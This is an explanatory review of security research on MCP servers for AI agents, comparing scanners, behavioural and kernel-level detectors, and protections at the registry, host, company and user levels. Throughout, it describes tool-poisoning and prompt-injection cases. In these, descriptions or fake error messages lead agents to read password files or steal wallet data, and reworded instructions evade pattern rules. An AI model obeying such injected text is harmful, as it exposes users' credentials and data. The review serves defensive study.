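Researchers have rarely tested scanners on large numbers of running servers, partly because getting someone else's server to run takes work. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) automates that work with a group of AI agents. The agents take a public code repository, infer what environment the server needs, build it, and diagnose and repair any failures. The researchers then confirm that the server responds by exchanging real protocol messages with it.

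Their collection, MCPZoo, contains 64,611 different servers, or 113,927 with duplicates, and more than 37,288 of them can be analyzed while running. Chen and colleagues then used it to measure the servers and the scanners people use to judge them.

The scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. The scanners also disagreed with one another.

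A user who followed this advice strictly could install about one server in 32. The high share of "risky" servers may reflect how the scanners count more than the servers themselves. If one alert from any scanner makes a server "risky", adding scanners can raise the share but not lower it. A correct alert also doesn't show that the developer meant harm, since most scanners look for accidental flaws as well. Because one server can set off several alerts, the hand check doesn't mean that fewer than half of the servers have a real problem.

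The share of flagged servers depends heavily on what counts as a finding. Island scanned 33,563 server builds containing 475,865 tools. *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 49% of the builds had at least one finding, excluding purely informational ones. Only 36% matched a rule that Island prioritizes for review, and Island did not present those matches as confirmed vulnerabilities.

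Scanners can disagree widely about agent skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on a large skill registry. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and just 468 were flagged by all three.

*After the Party* (2026) examined three scanners on skills written for the agent OpenClaw. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three covered. The researchers weighted the results to a reference set of 276 cases they had built, and found that the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that should have been flagged. About 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged should have been flagged too.

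Skills are mostly text, so these rates may not apply to MCP servers. Still, they suggest that a clean result from several scanners does not prove safety. Running scanners together catches more if they miss different items, but the user also has to deal with every scanner's false alarms.

### Cisco's rules on altered servers

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (September 2026), King, Zhang and colleagues tested a scanner on attacks whose success they could confirm. They altered the source code of 31 real servers to imitate a compromised package, producing 82 malicious versions. They then had an agent use the servers in recorded sessions, and counted a session as malicious only if the attack had visibly taken effect.

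Cisco's scanner then checked the list of tools from each session. It ran offline with all ten of its bundled rule sets, but without a language model or a connection to Cisco's service. It flagged 15.9% of the 731 malicious sessions and 16.3% of the other 1,140, which is about as well as flagging sessions at random would have done.

The 16.3% probably overstates the false alarms from a scanner that runs before the agent starts work, because some of the 1,140 other sessions involved a malicious server whose attack never took effect. If the scanner flagged a poisoned description in one of those sessions, it was right about the server, but King and colleagues counted the flag as a false positive. They needed this definition because they were mainly studying detectors that watch what happens while an agent works.

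The low detection rate is harder to dismiss, because the scanner missed 615 of the 731 attacks that worked. But the test used the scanner's most limited configuration, so the result doesn't show how well the model judge, the cloud service or the behavioural mode would have done.

### Tests on accidental flaws

Other researchers have compared scanners on vulnerable servers, whose developers made mistakes. These results can't stand in for tests on malicious ones.

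Zha and colleagues ran several tools on the same 100 real servers, assuming that every server was honest, and tried to reproduce each reported flaw on an isolated machine. They confirmed 70 of AI-Infra-Guard's 191 reports (37%). Many of its false alarms came from ordinary behaviour, such as error messages that it flagged as information leaks. They confirmed 124 of the 150 reports from their own tool, SCAN-MCP (83%), but it missed 43 flaws that AI-Infra-Guard had found.

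Cisco's behavioural mode, which checks whether a tool's code matches its description, produced only two reports on the 100 servers. Both were wrong, so its precision was zero. But the mode should rarely find a mismatch on benign servers, and two false alarms across 754 tools would be a good result for a detector of malicious servers if it also caught the malicious ones. This test could not show whether it does.

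The system in *VIPER-MCP* reads code and then tries to exploit each suspected flaw. This takes about 15 minutes per server on average, and no more than half an hour for 90% of servers.

Oliveira and Fiser used a Gemini-based agent to scan their collection of servers, and it reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent using the same model removed the obvious errors, leaving just over 15,000. They then gave a random sample of 2,287 to an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted only 438. Human reviewers confirmed 93 of those. Switching models removed a much larger share of the alerts than rechecking with the same model, but about four in five of the remaining alerts were still wrong.

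### Parts the scanner does not read

The simplest reason a scanner misses an attack is that it doesn't check the part of the server containing it. This explains most of mcp-scan's result, since it mainly checked tool descriptions, while the test servers used every part of a server to attack.

Of King and colleagues' 82 malicious server versions, 52 changed only the server's behaviour and left the tool list identical to the original. Some of these secretly recorded requests, and others read password files during an otherwise normal tool call. A scanner that reads only the tool list could therefore recognize at most 30 of the 82, or 37%.

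Reading the source code solves much of this, but only if the scanner has the code that will run. A scan of the Oura clone's source code would have found nothing wrong, because the malware was only in the downloadable release.

SCAN-MCP also misses malicious code in outside packages, because it follows a tool's code through the project's own files but stops wherever that code calls an external library. This keeps the analysis manageable, since a server may depend on dozens of packages, but a server with a hijacked dependency, like the one that fetched the poisoned litellm release, would look clean. To catch these cases, a registry has to scan the finished package and everything it installs.

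### Parts judged one at a time

A scanner can read every part of a server and still miss an attack that combines two of them. Zha and colleagues describe a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The second tool refuses dangerous commands, but it checks only the text of the request. An attacker can use the first tool to write a forbidden command into a file, then use the second to run the file. Neither tool's code calls the other, so a program that traces function calls finds no connection.

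SCAN-MCP looks for such connections directly. For every pair of tools on a server, it uses a language model to judge whether the output or side effects of one could feed the other. It checks each pair in both directions, so a server with 32 tools requires 32 × 31 = 992 queries. Fixed checks then keep only chains of at most four tools that start from input an attacker can control and end in something harmful.

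SCAN-MCP reported 20 chains on the 100 servers, and Zha and colleagues reproduced 19 of them. AI-Infra-Guard, Cisco's scanner and Semgrep, a widely used code checker, reported none. To check whether the attacks depended on combining tools, the researchers repeated the 19 attacks using only the last tool in each chain, and none worked.

These chains arose by accident on honest servers, but a malicious developer can build one on purpose, as Huang and colleagues did when they split harmful code between two tools. It is unclear whether SCAN-MCP would catch deliberate splits, because its designers assumed that servers are honest. It also examines one server at a time, so it would miss an attack in which a malicious server gets the model to misuse a different server's email tool.

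### Rules written for known attacks

Fixed rules are fast, consistent and cheap to run, but they detect attacks by features that an attacker can change. King and colleagues traced many of the Cisco scanner's misses to this. They write that the scanner's patterns come from published research on tool poisoning. One of its rules looks for coercive instructions by searching for particular phrases, and it missed descriptions King and colleagues had written that gave the model similar orders in different words.

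The same rules also flag harmless text. In *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt ran three scanners on 33 local servers with 433 tools. Cisco's pattern rules produced 27 hits in ten of the servers, and Cankurt reviewed them and judged only six to be genuine concerns. Ordinary instructions to call one tool before another triggered all eight prompt-injection hits. Nine more hits were in a single browser-control server, whose tools are meant to take screenshots and run scripts.

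Since honest and malicious developers can word such instructions identically, loosening the rules to catch more paraphrases would flag more honest developers as well.

Kraishan checked a pattern scanner by hand and found it accurate for narrow, distinctive signatures, but much less accurate where the danger depended on how the program later used a piece of data. A rule that matches an address known to receive stolen data, or a launch command that exposes the whole disk, is therefore likely to be accurate.

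Adding a language model helps with paraphrases because the model responds to meaning as well as exact wording. In the tests on OpenClaw skills, static analysis caught 22% of the skills that deserved a flag, and 75% of its flags were correct. A language model caught 61%, with a fairly small drop in precision to 67%.

### Wording that looks harmless

A language model can interpret a text correctly and still miss that it is malicious. AI-Infra-Guard detected none of the servers with misleading server metadata or resource metadata, and only two of the ten with malicious tool output. Zhao and colleagues attribute its poor results on text to subtle wording that its model failed to recognize as an attack.

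Many of these attacks use false text that looks ordinary. A server named "official-paypal-server" is malicious only if PayPal didn't publish it, and nothing in the name or the code shows whether it did. In the system-log example, the false note that someone has already fixed the security problems would be normal in a log. A scanner would need facts from outside the server to judge either one.

Those facts exist in the PayPal case because the official registry verifies publishers. A scanner could check the registry's record and report that a server whose name suggests PayPal was published by someone else. No one keeps a similar record for a false stock recommendation or a misleading line in a log, so a scanner can at most warn that a tool could mislead.

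Scanners that read code can also miss malicious tool output. They can find a misleading sentence if the developer wrote it in the code, but if the tool fetches the sentence from a website when it runs, the code contains only a web address. Kosman's weather tool worked this way, passing on a false error message from an outside service.

### Code on someone else's machine

A user's scanner normally can't inspect the code a remote server is running, and any published source code may differ from it. MCPZoo includes running servers, but Chen and colleagues built them from public repositories, so it doesn't solve this problem.

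Of AI-Infra-Guard's 63 detections in A1 to A11, 37 were of malicious code in a server's start-up, tools, resources or prompt templates. Without access to the code, it would have had little evidence in those cases, and would have been left mainly with attacks through metadata and output, the kinds it handled worst.

A scanner can still connect to a remote server, read its tool list and call its tools with test data. This may reveal injected instructions in the replies, but it won't expose an operator who keeps a copy of every document and returns an accurate summary, because keeping a copy doesn't change the reply.

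### Changes after the scan

A scan checks a server at one moment, but about half of the servers with several versions in the official registry have changed what they advertise. Scanning each new version would help, but it takes many more scans and misses changes that a remote server's operator makes without releasing a new version.

Frequent scans may not help either. The Deadbugz server changed its descriptions only after a client's third tool call. A scanner that connects as a new client and only reads the tool list would get the harmless descriptions every time, even while the server was sending malicious ones to a regular user. A program has to watch the user's own connection to catch this.

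Some scanners have offered this. The older documentation of mcp-scan, reproduced in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, describes it as a tool for both scanning and monitoring MCP connections. Shen and colleagues credit it with covering four of the 38 threats on their list, including rug pulls. They credit AI-Infra-Guard with only two, command injection and sandbox escape. That seems too low given its results on poisoned text, even though those were weak, so their comparison is a better guide to what each tool is for than to how well it works.

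### What the makers have changed

None of the three makers seems to have published a reply to these tests. Their software has changed since then, and the 2025 results describe versions that many users no longer run.

According to its documentation, Snyk's scanner now covers servers, tools, prompt templates, resources and skills. Version 0.6 and later use a new analysis service, dated 10 July 2026, and report results by risk. Snyk plans to retire the previous line. The older documentation already mentioned tools, prompts and resources, so the wider list is less of an advance than it may appear. The change in method is more promising. Rubinlake's *Agent Scan* reports that Snyk uses both language models and fixed rules to examine skills, including their instructions and what they execute. If Snyk judges MCP servers the same way, its scanner should depend less on exact phrases than one that uses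 only rules.

Cisco's scanner already has a feature aimed at the largest group of attacks it missed in King and colleagues' test. Its behavioural mode compares a tool's code with its description, and 52 of the 82 malicious versions changed the code but not the description. King and colleagues had the source code for all 82 but gave the scanner only the tool lists. Running the behavioural mode on those versions and on the 31 unaltered servers would show how many attacks it catches and how often it raises false alarms.

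## Can a detector that watches a server's behaviour do better?

A detector that runs a server and checks what it does can raise far fewer false alarms than a scanner that only reads it. But in the main comparison so far, such a detector caught no more malicious servers than the best scanner. Huang and colleagues built one, Connor, to test local servers before anyone uses them. King and colleagues trained several detectors on records of the requests an agent's tools made to the operating system.

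### How Connor tests a server

Connor looks for differences between what a tool is supposed to do and what it does. It doesn't need a list of known attacks, although it uses lists of risky commands and operations to decide where to look. A test has five steps:

1. Connor checks the launch command and, if it is malicious, stops before running it.
2. A language model reads each tool's description and input format, and separates the tool's purpose from any instructions hidden in the text.
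3. The model writes several ordinary requests that suit this purpose, and an agent carries them out in a simulated host. The agent can use the server's tools and 13 built-in ones modelled on Cursor's, which include reading files and running commands.
4. After each action, Connor records what the agent read, which tools and resources it used, and which functions in the server's code ran. The model then summarizes what those functions do.
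5. The model compares the action with the tool's purpose, taking earlier actions into account, and allows it, gives a warning or blocks it. A block ends the test and marks the server as malicious.

For example, a flight-search tool's description might also tell the agent to read a password file and pass the contents to a booking tool. In step 2, Connor reduces the purpose to finding flights. If the agent then reads the file and the booking tool's code sends it to an outside address, neither action fits that purpose. If Connor had left the hidden instruction in the purpose, the theft would have looked like normal operation.

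GPT-5 makes the judgements. The agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4, the model against which attacks succeeded most often in the researchers' earlier tests, because Connor would miss an attack that the agent resisted.

Connor relies on source code more than the word "behaviour" suggests. It records which functions ran, then analyses their code to determine what they do with their inputs and whether they perform sensitive operations. It doesn't record the files that a server's code opens or the connections it makes. When the researchers removed this code analysis, recall fell from 91.1% to 28.4%, because Connor was left with mostly the text passing between the agent and the tools, where hidden code like postmark-mcp's leaves no sign.

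### Results on test servers

Huang and colleagues tested Connor on 134 malicious servers and 130 harmless ones. Of the malicious servers, 114 were their own and 20 came from other researchers. They took the harmless ones from public marketplaces and checked them by hand. They also ran three scanners on the same servers: mcp-scan, AI-Infra-Guard and Ant Group's MCPScan, which is a different program from mcp-scan.

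They report precision, the share of flagged servers that really are malicious, as well as recall. The F1-score combines the two into one number, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For Connor, this gives 2 × 0.984 × 0.911 / (0.984 + 0.911) = 0.946, or 94.6%.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-scan | 60.5% | 58.2% | 59.3% |
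| MCPScan | 75.0% | 69.4% | 72.1% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 81.8% | 91.0% | 86.2% |
| Connor | 98.4% | 91.1% | 94.6% |

Connor and AI-Infra-Guard each caught about 122 of the 134 malicious servers, but Connor wrongly flagged only two of the 130 harmless servers, compared with about 27 for AI-Infra-Guard. In Zhao and colleagues' test, AI-Infra-Guard found only a little over half of the malicious servers, but that test ran it with GPT-4o instead of GPT-5 and on different servers.

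One of Connor's two false alarms was for a music downloader that could fetch a file from any web address. The other was for an image tool that returned nothing. The agent then tried to download the image by running a command, and Connor wrongly attributed the agent's action to the server.

Connor missed 12 servers, including nine of the 20 from other researchers. It caught 97% of the servers its own developers had written but only 55% of the others. Most of this gap comes from the study's definition of an attack. Eight of those nine servers returned false information or leaked only made-up test data, which Huang and colleagues don't count as compromising a system. Without those eight, Connor caught 11 of the remaining 12 servers from other researchers. That sample is too small to show how well it handles attacks its developers did not design, and the study did not include servers built specifically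 to evade it.

The language models cost $48.60 for the whole test, or about 18 cents per server. Summarizing all of the tools' code instead of just the relevant parts would have raised the bill to $139.70 without improving the results. Huang and colleagues don't report how long the tests took.

Running a server can also help when a code scanner handles the server's programming language badly. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested both approaches on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The code scan missed all seven written in JavaScript, while running the servers in a sandbox exposed all nine.

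### Two malicious servers among 1,672

Huang and colleagues also used Connor to search for real attacks. They collected 13,526 servers from six marketplaces and kept the 1,802 that were written in Python or JavaScript and ran without any set-up. After setting aside the 130 harmless test servers, they scanned the other 1,672. Connor flagged nine, of which two were malicious:

- **mcp-pdftool-plus** had a tool for reading PDF files. The tool's code decoded a hidden command and ran it, which opened a reverse shell. The package is no longer on PyPI.
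- **mcp-server-todo** offered a to-do list. When an agent asked to see the list, the server returned text that claimed there was a system error and told the agent to call the tool for adding items. That tool's code then searched the machine for cryptocurrency wallet files and sent out their contents. The researchers reported the server to npm, which hosted it, and to Glama, which listed it.

The to-do server used injected text to trigger malicious code in another tool. Huang and colleagues had tested this combination in the laboratory, but it is rare among known attacks. They don't say whether either server had any victims.

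AI-Infra-Guard also flagged both servers, but among 165 alerts, and MCPScan flagged them among 577. mcp-scan raised 212 alerts and missed both. Connor's advantage was giving a reviewer nine servers to read instead of hundreds.

Some of Connor's seven false alarms again came from the agent's own actions. For example, when a tool failed because some software was missing, the agent tried to install it. Others involved tools that run whatever code they receive, so Connor couldn't compare their behaviour with any fixed purpose.

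Connor's recall on the marketplace servers is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 1,672 were malicious. Kraishan makes the same point about vulnerability scanning, where researchers can check a scanner's alerts by hand but can't count the problems it missed in unreviewed code. Huang and colleagues describe hand checks only for the servers that Connor flagged, so the other tools' alerts may also include malicious servers.

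### Learning from operating-system records

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or connect to a network. Each request it makes to the kernel is called a system call. A record of these calls can therefore expose a theft that never appears in a tool's description or result.

King and colleagues recorded 4,047 sessions in which an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 worked in a fresh container. About half of the sessions used MCP servers, including versions of 31 real servers that the researchers had altered. The rest covered other threats, such as poisoned files and web pages. Sessions produced about 3,500 recorded events on average. The researchers also kept the list of tools and the agent's full conversation.

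Falco, a widely used program that checks system calls against fixed rules, was useless on this data because its ready-made rules raised an alarm in every session, harmless or not. They flag starting a command shell or writing a hidden temporary file as suspicious, which makes sense on a web server, but Claude's command-line program routinely does both.

The researchers then trained their own detectors. The best one that used only system calls was a version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. It read a short summary of each session, which gave the number of calls of each type, the network addresses contacted and the names of temporary files. On the MCP sessions, it caught 98.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other sessions. Cisco's offline rules had caught 15.9% of the same attacks.

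However, the detector's training data included the same kinds of attack and probably other recordings of the same altered servers, since the 731 malicious sessions came from at most 82 altered versions.

In a harder test, the researchers withheld one family of attacks at a time from training and then tested the detector on it. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless session, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Llama averaged 0.922 across seven families, but only 0.759 after the researchers hid most network addresses and temporary file names and retrained it. Much of its success on unfamiliar attacks therefore depended on details that an attacker can change, although hiding them also removed some legitimate evidence.

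The detector's performance also varied with the agent. The researchers trained it on Claude's sessions, then tested it on the same kinds of attack against an agent that used a Mistral model and different software. The detector averaged 0.849, with a perfect score on injected commands but only 0.605 on stolen credentials. The weakness on credentials is serious because real attackers often target them.

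System calls and conversations reveal different attacks. When a server secretly copied data into a log, detectors using system calls averaged 0.976, and those using the conversation and tool list averaged 0.586. When a retrieved document planted a misleading reference, detectors using the conversation and tool list did better, averaging 0.906 compared with 0.703 for those using system calls. Most of the ten detectors did best with both kinds of evidence.

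These detectors judge a session after it has ended, so they can prompt a user to change a stolen password but can't prevent the theft. They also depend on recording an agent inside a container. King and colleagues leave agents built into desktop applications and code editors to future work, so their work doesn't cover Claude Desktop or Cursor as people usually run them.

### Why most alarms are still false

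Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if malicious servers are rare. Suppose that a detector has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. These two rates are only an illustration. If the 1,672 marketplace servers contain two malicious ones, the detector will on average catch 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 of them and wrongly flag 1,670 × 0.05 = 83.5 harmless ones. The share of its alarms that are correct is:

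1.9 / (1.9 + 83.5) = 2.2%

Connor's measured rates give a better result:

| Rates used | Recall | False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 95% | 5% | 1.9 | 83.5 | 2.2% |
| Connor on the test servers | 91.1% | 1.5% (2 of 130) | 1.8 | 25.7 | 6.6% |
| Connor in the marketplaces | Unknown | 0.4% (7 of 1,670) | 2 | 7 | 22% |

Connor did better in the marketplaces than its test results predicted, but the test produced only two false alarms among 130 servers, too few for a reliable prediction. The true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%.

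The F1-score also depends on how common malicious servers are. Just over half of the servers in Connor's test were malicious. If Connor's recall was the same in the marketplaces, its F1-score there was about 36%, compared with 94.6% in the test. For half of all alarms there to be correct, a detector with 95% recall could wrongly flag only about one in 880 harmless servers.

The rate of malicious servers is also uncertain. Even if Connor missed none, finding two in 1,672 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 7,000 and 1 in 230.

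A detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. A randomly chosen server had about a 1 in 836 chance of being malicious, while a server that Connor flagged had a 2 in 9 chance. A marketplace can easily have someone review the code of the nine flagged servers. But if a host automatically blocked every flagged server, most of the servers it blocked would be harmless.

The kernel-level detector classifies sessions rather than servers, so false alarms accumulate with use. At a rate of 2.6%, a user would get about one false alarm in every 38 harmless sessions.

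### Servers that behave well during a test

Connor analyzes only the functions that run during its test, so it may miss an attack in a function that never runs. When a function does run, Connor can find a harmful branch in its code even if the conditions for that branch aren't met. Connor also writes requests for one tool at a time, so it may not trigger an attack that needs a user to call several tools in a particular order. Huang and colleagues suggest also running Connor on a real host, where it could follow whatever the user does, but by then the server is already in use.

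Many servers can't be tested automatically. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) tried to run servers from public repositories and found that some were hard to start without help. Only 1,802 of the servers collected for Connor, or 13%, were suitable, because the researchers excluded any that needed configuration, such as an account key. A server for a commercial email service normally needs a key, so Connor probably couldn't have tested postmark-mcp unless someone supplied one.

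*My Credentials, Please* (2026) had a similar problem with a larger collection. It began with 21,097 listings from nine registries, left out remote servers and those without available code, and obtained code-analysis results for 4,292, about a fifth of the listings.

### Remote servers

Connor works only on local servers, and recording a remote server's system calls would require access to its operator's machine. An outsider can only send requests and examine the replies. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers on the public internet this way and found many security flaws, 68 of which now have official advisories. But it looked for accidental flaws, which the right request can often expose, rather than for operators who secretly keep users' documents.

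Connor's 28.4% recall without code analysis gives a rough idea of how much a detector would lose on remote servers. That figure is probably too optimistic, because it includes malicious launch commands, which remote servers don't have.

### Harm that fits the stated purpose

A tool can also steal data while doing its normal job. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a tool that reads text from scanned documents by sending them to an approved online service. The tool secretly kept a salary sheet from an earlier request. When the user later asked it to read an invoice, it sent the service both documents. The service was allowed to see financial documents but not personnel records.

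Aun and colleagues ran the tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a program from Meta that uses the kernel to control which files and network addresses a tool can reach. It blocked every attempt to send data directly to an unapproved address, but the salary sheet got through in every trial. In a wider test with 91 variants of such attacks, a list of approved addresses stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own machine and none of the 20 that used an approved address. They don't regard these misses as a bug in Meta's program, which controls where data goes and isn't meant to check which data it is.

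A detector that compares a tool's behaviour with its purpose has a similar difficulty, because this tool is meant to upload documents. Connor might detect code that stores old documents, but many legitimate tools keep files to save time. To identify the theft, it would need information about which documents each service is allowed to receive, which the tool's description doesn't contain.

### False information

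False information is outside Connor's scope, but Connor still warned when test servers returned invented stock prices or the same weather report every time. It didn't block the servers, so the study counted them as missed. Kernel-level detectors have no advantage here. King and colleagues list manipulated tool results among the attacks that leave no usable trace in their records, because a server makes the same system calls whether the price it returns is true or false.

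## What protects users besides scanning?

Registries, hosts, companies and users can all limit the danger from malicious servers without recognizing each attack. A sandbox would help most against the attacks found so far, because six of the eight known campaigns relied on ordinary malware.

Zhao and colleagues recommend many of the defences below. Their only experiment on these defences involved system prompts, so this table is based on how each defence works rather than on measured results.

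| Defence | Helps against | Leaves | In use in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry: proof of the publisher's identity | False names (A1) | Attacks by a verified publisher | Yes, in the official registry |
| Registry: review before listing | Visible code, settings and descriptions (A1 to A5, A7, A8, A10, A11) | Later changes, remote code and most outputs (A6, A9, A12) | In some catalogues, but not the official registry |
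| Registry: signed releases | Tampering by outsiders | A developer who signs a malicious release | MCP does not require them |
| Host: checks on launch settings | A2 | Malicious code behind a normal command | Required only for one-click installation |
| Host: sandbox | Damage from A2, A3, A5, A8 and A11 | Misleading text and remote servers | Recommended, not required |
| Host: new consent after a change | Rug pulls in metadata (A4, A7, A10) | Changed code, and servers that were malicious from the start | Separate programs offer it; MCP has no settled rule |
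| Host: output filtering | Obvious instructions in A6, A9 and A12 | False information | Some add-on products; none of the three hosts Zhao and colleagues tested in 2025 |
| Host: approval prompts | Actions the model takes after reading A4, A6, A9 or A12 | Hidden code (A3, A5, A8, A11) and false information | Common, but they may hide important details |
| Company: allowlist | All twelve, from unapproved servers | Approved servers that turn harmful | Available in some products |
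| Company: gateway | Harmful text and outgoing data | What a local server's code does on the machine | Several products |
| User: few rights and separate accounts | Damage from hidden code or a misled agent | Misuse of data the server needs | Depends on the user |

### Registries

The official registry verifies who controls a GitHub account or web domain but leaves code review to others. Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* ban malware, even for research, and ban servers that falsely imply a connection with another organization. The rule against false connections would cover an impostor such as "official-paypal-server", but it could be enforced only after someone noticed the server.

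Mass-created servers also count as spam under Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy*, so the maintainers could remove them without proving that each one was malicious. The maintainers say their capacity for active moderation is limited, so they depend partly on reports.

Model Context Protocol asks anyone who finds a malicious server to report it first to the package registry, such as npm, and then to the MCP Registry. The first report can do more good, because npm can stop new downloads of the package, whereas the MCP Registry controls only its own listing.

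Developers can't edit the metadata of a version they have published in the MCP Registry. They have to publish a new version, which leaves a record of the change. This makes it easier to investigate a rug pull, but it doesn't prevent one.

A digital signature shows that a release came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. This helps if an attacker replaces a download without having the key. It does not stop a malicious developer, who can sign the harmful version too. Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter* lists a proposal, Attested Tool-Server Admission, for checking a server's credentials before a client uses the server. The proposal was still a draft in June 2026.

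Zhao and colleagues want platforms to also run each server, examine its text and compare its behaviour with its description. Anthropic's directories and Stacklok's registry already review servers. According to Zorz, Corelight's tests of pinned servers led one company that hosts an exchange for AI agents to check submissions for dependencies that can change after installation, and led another vendor to start repackaging its server.

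### Hosts

A host can inspect a launch command before running it. Model Context Protocol recommends that hosts highlight commands that use administrator rights, delete files or contact the network, and warn users about access to login keys. Such a warning could alert users to the Docker configuration that opens their whole disk, but it wouldn't reliably stop a server like MIOU's because it can't show what an ordinary-looking command will start.

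The host also has to protect its settings from its own agent. In an advisory cited by the security company Cantina, Cursor disclosed that injected text could lead its agent to add a malicious server. Cursor responded by blocking the agent from changing sensitive MCP files without the user's approval.

A sandbox gives a server few rights at first, and the user adds the ones it needs, such as access to one folder or one web address. MIOU's servers claimed to check trading points, which should require little more than a connection to an exchange. A sandbox with those limits could have blocked the payload's download and kept the password stealer from reading the browser's files.

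A sandbox would have done much less against postmark-mcp, because an email server has to send email and the hidden copies went out with the genuine messages. The host or the user also has to set the sandbox's limits, because a malicious developer can write a configuration that gives the server access to everything.

Pinning a server's version prevents some rug pulls, but Corelight found that the server's dependencies can still change unless the user freezes them too. Comparing tool descriptions with the approved text could have caught Deadbugz, provided the host kept checking after the third tool call. The host should show users exactly which words have changed.

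As of June 2026, MCP's maintainers had not settled how hosts should treat such changes. The *Security Charter* leaves open whether a change after approval is a new version, a reason to ask for approval again, or a security event.

Output filters, like text scanners, can block an obvious command but not a plausible falsehood. A host can also add safety instructions to its system prompt. Cursor's prompt protected GPT-4o from a poisoned description but did little for the other models tested.

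Approval prompts help only when a person can see a dangerous action before it happens, so they don't stop start-up attacks like MIOU's. The November 2025 Model Context Protocol specification requires consent before every tool call. Zhao and colleagues instead suggest requiring approval for certain tools and restricting calls that don't fit the task, such as web access during a file inspection. Their approach should produce fewer prompts, which matters because people stop reading them. But the host then has to decide which calls are risky, and a mistake could let an attack through without a prompt.

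### Companies

A company can restrict employees to an allowlist of approved servers. When the official registry opened, the Model Context Protocol project expected companies with strict security needs to run private registries that draw on the official registry's data. Some hosts can enforce an allowlist. In GitHub Copilot, for example, an administrator can choose a registry and limit developers to the servers in it.

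Cantina recommends letting employees choose an approved server by its identifier while the company's system supplies the launch command, so employees don't have to paste commands from a stranger's documentation. This should prevent most attacks through launch settings, but the company still has to review the server's code and check each update.

A gateway is a program that sits between hosts and servers and enforces the company's rules. It can refuse a tool call, record it or inspect the data going out. MCP-Guard is a research system of this kind. It first applies quick pattern checks, then uses a trained detector for subtler attacks, and sends uncertain cases to a language model. This order saves money because the language model doesn't have to read every message.

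However, a gateway can inspect only the traffic that passes through it. A local server can read a password file and send it directly to the attacker without putting anything suspicious in its MCP messages. The company therefore also needs a sandbox or separate network controls, and it has to prevent employees from connecting to servers without the gateway.

These controls matter most on machines with powerful access. In Corelight's lab, Zorz reports, one administrator's servers connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall, over 1,600 times in a week. A malicious dependency in one of those servers could have reached much of the company's network.

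### Users

Zhao and colleagues advise users to inspect a local server's source code and to run the server under a separate computer account with as few rights as possible. The restricted account is more practical for most people, since it doesn't require them to recognize malicious code. It can keep the server from reading the user's documents, browser passwords and login keys, but it won't protect any password the user gives to the server.

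The same principle applies to online accounts. Users can let an agent read their calendar without letting it delete events. Giving the agent a separate mailbox limits email theft to the messages in that mailbox. Neither measure prevents a server from giving false answers.

Remote servers can ask for more permissions than they need. MCP's guidance recommends starting with a minimal set and requesting more when a task requires it. But if the server doesn't specify that starting set, then under MCP's rules the client should request every permission the server lists. The client usually can't judge which ones are necessary, so the user has to notice and refuse the excess.

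### Where the defences are missing

*MCP-DPT* compares 13 defences with 49 attacks. It assigns each attack to the layer that could stop it earliest: the model, host, client, server, network or registry. It also names a second layer in case the first fails.

The registry is the first layer of protection against a rug pull, and the host is the second. The registry can examine only what the developer has submitted, so if a server changes its behaviour later, the change may be detectable only while the host is using the server. A company that relied on the registry's approval alone would then have no protection.

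The 13 defences compared focus heavily on tools. Eleven cover tool poisoning, but none covers malicious binary files (a form of A9) or hijacking the order of an agent's actions (a form of A4 and A6). Only two directly protect the model's choice of tools. Network attacks get very little coverage, mostly from a gateway made by Lasso Security.

When a server is malicious, gaps in the host matter more than gaps in the network, because an attacker who runs the server receives its messages without having to intercept them. The host can still restrict what the server and the model do.

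These results show what each defence is designed to handle. *MCP-DPT* counts an attack as covered if a defence is in a position to stop it, but doesn't measure how often the defence succeeds. For example, it counts Cisco's scanner as covering tool poisoning, although the scanner's offline rules missed most of the attacks in King and colleagues' test.

The percentages are also unreliable. One table lists ToolHive as covering every registry attack, while another lists it as covering none. The text first describes registries as one of the best-protected layers and later as one of the neglected ones. The shortage of host and network defences is better supported, because it appears in both tables.

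### Who should be responsible?

In April 2026, OX Security described the ability of MCP's development kits to run any launch command as a dangerous architectural choice. It proposed four changes, which flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists:

- Replace free-form launch commands with a manifest, a fixed description of what a server may run.
- Block high-risk programs by default.
- Require users to turn on a "dangerous mode" for launch commands with changing arguments.
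- Have marketplaces require security manifests signed by developers with verified identities.

Anthropic reportedly declined all four. OX says Anthropic considers the design a secure default and expects developers to check the input to their own applications. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that Anthropic's only on-the-record word was "expected".

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". The development kits don't try to protect the host from it, and anyone who runs local servers with reduced rights is responsible for enforcing those limits. According to the specification, MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level.

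OX calls this "Fault-Diversion" because it passes a difficult job to many separate developers. The objection is reasonable, since a safer default in the official kits would reach many applications at once, including those whose developers know little about security.

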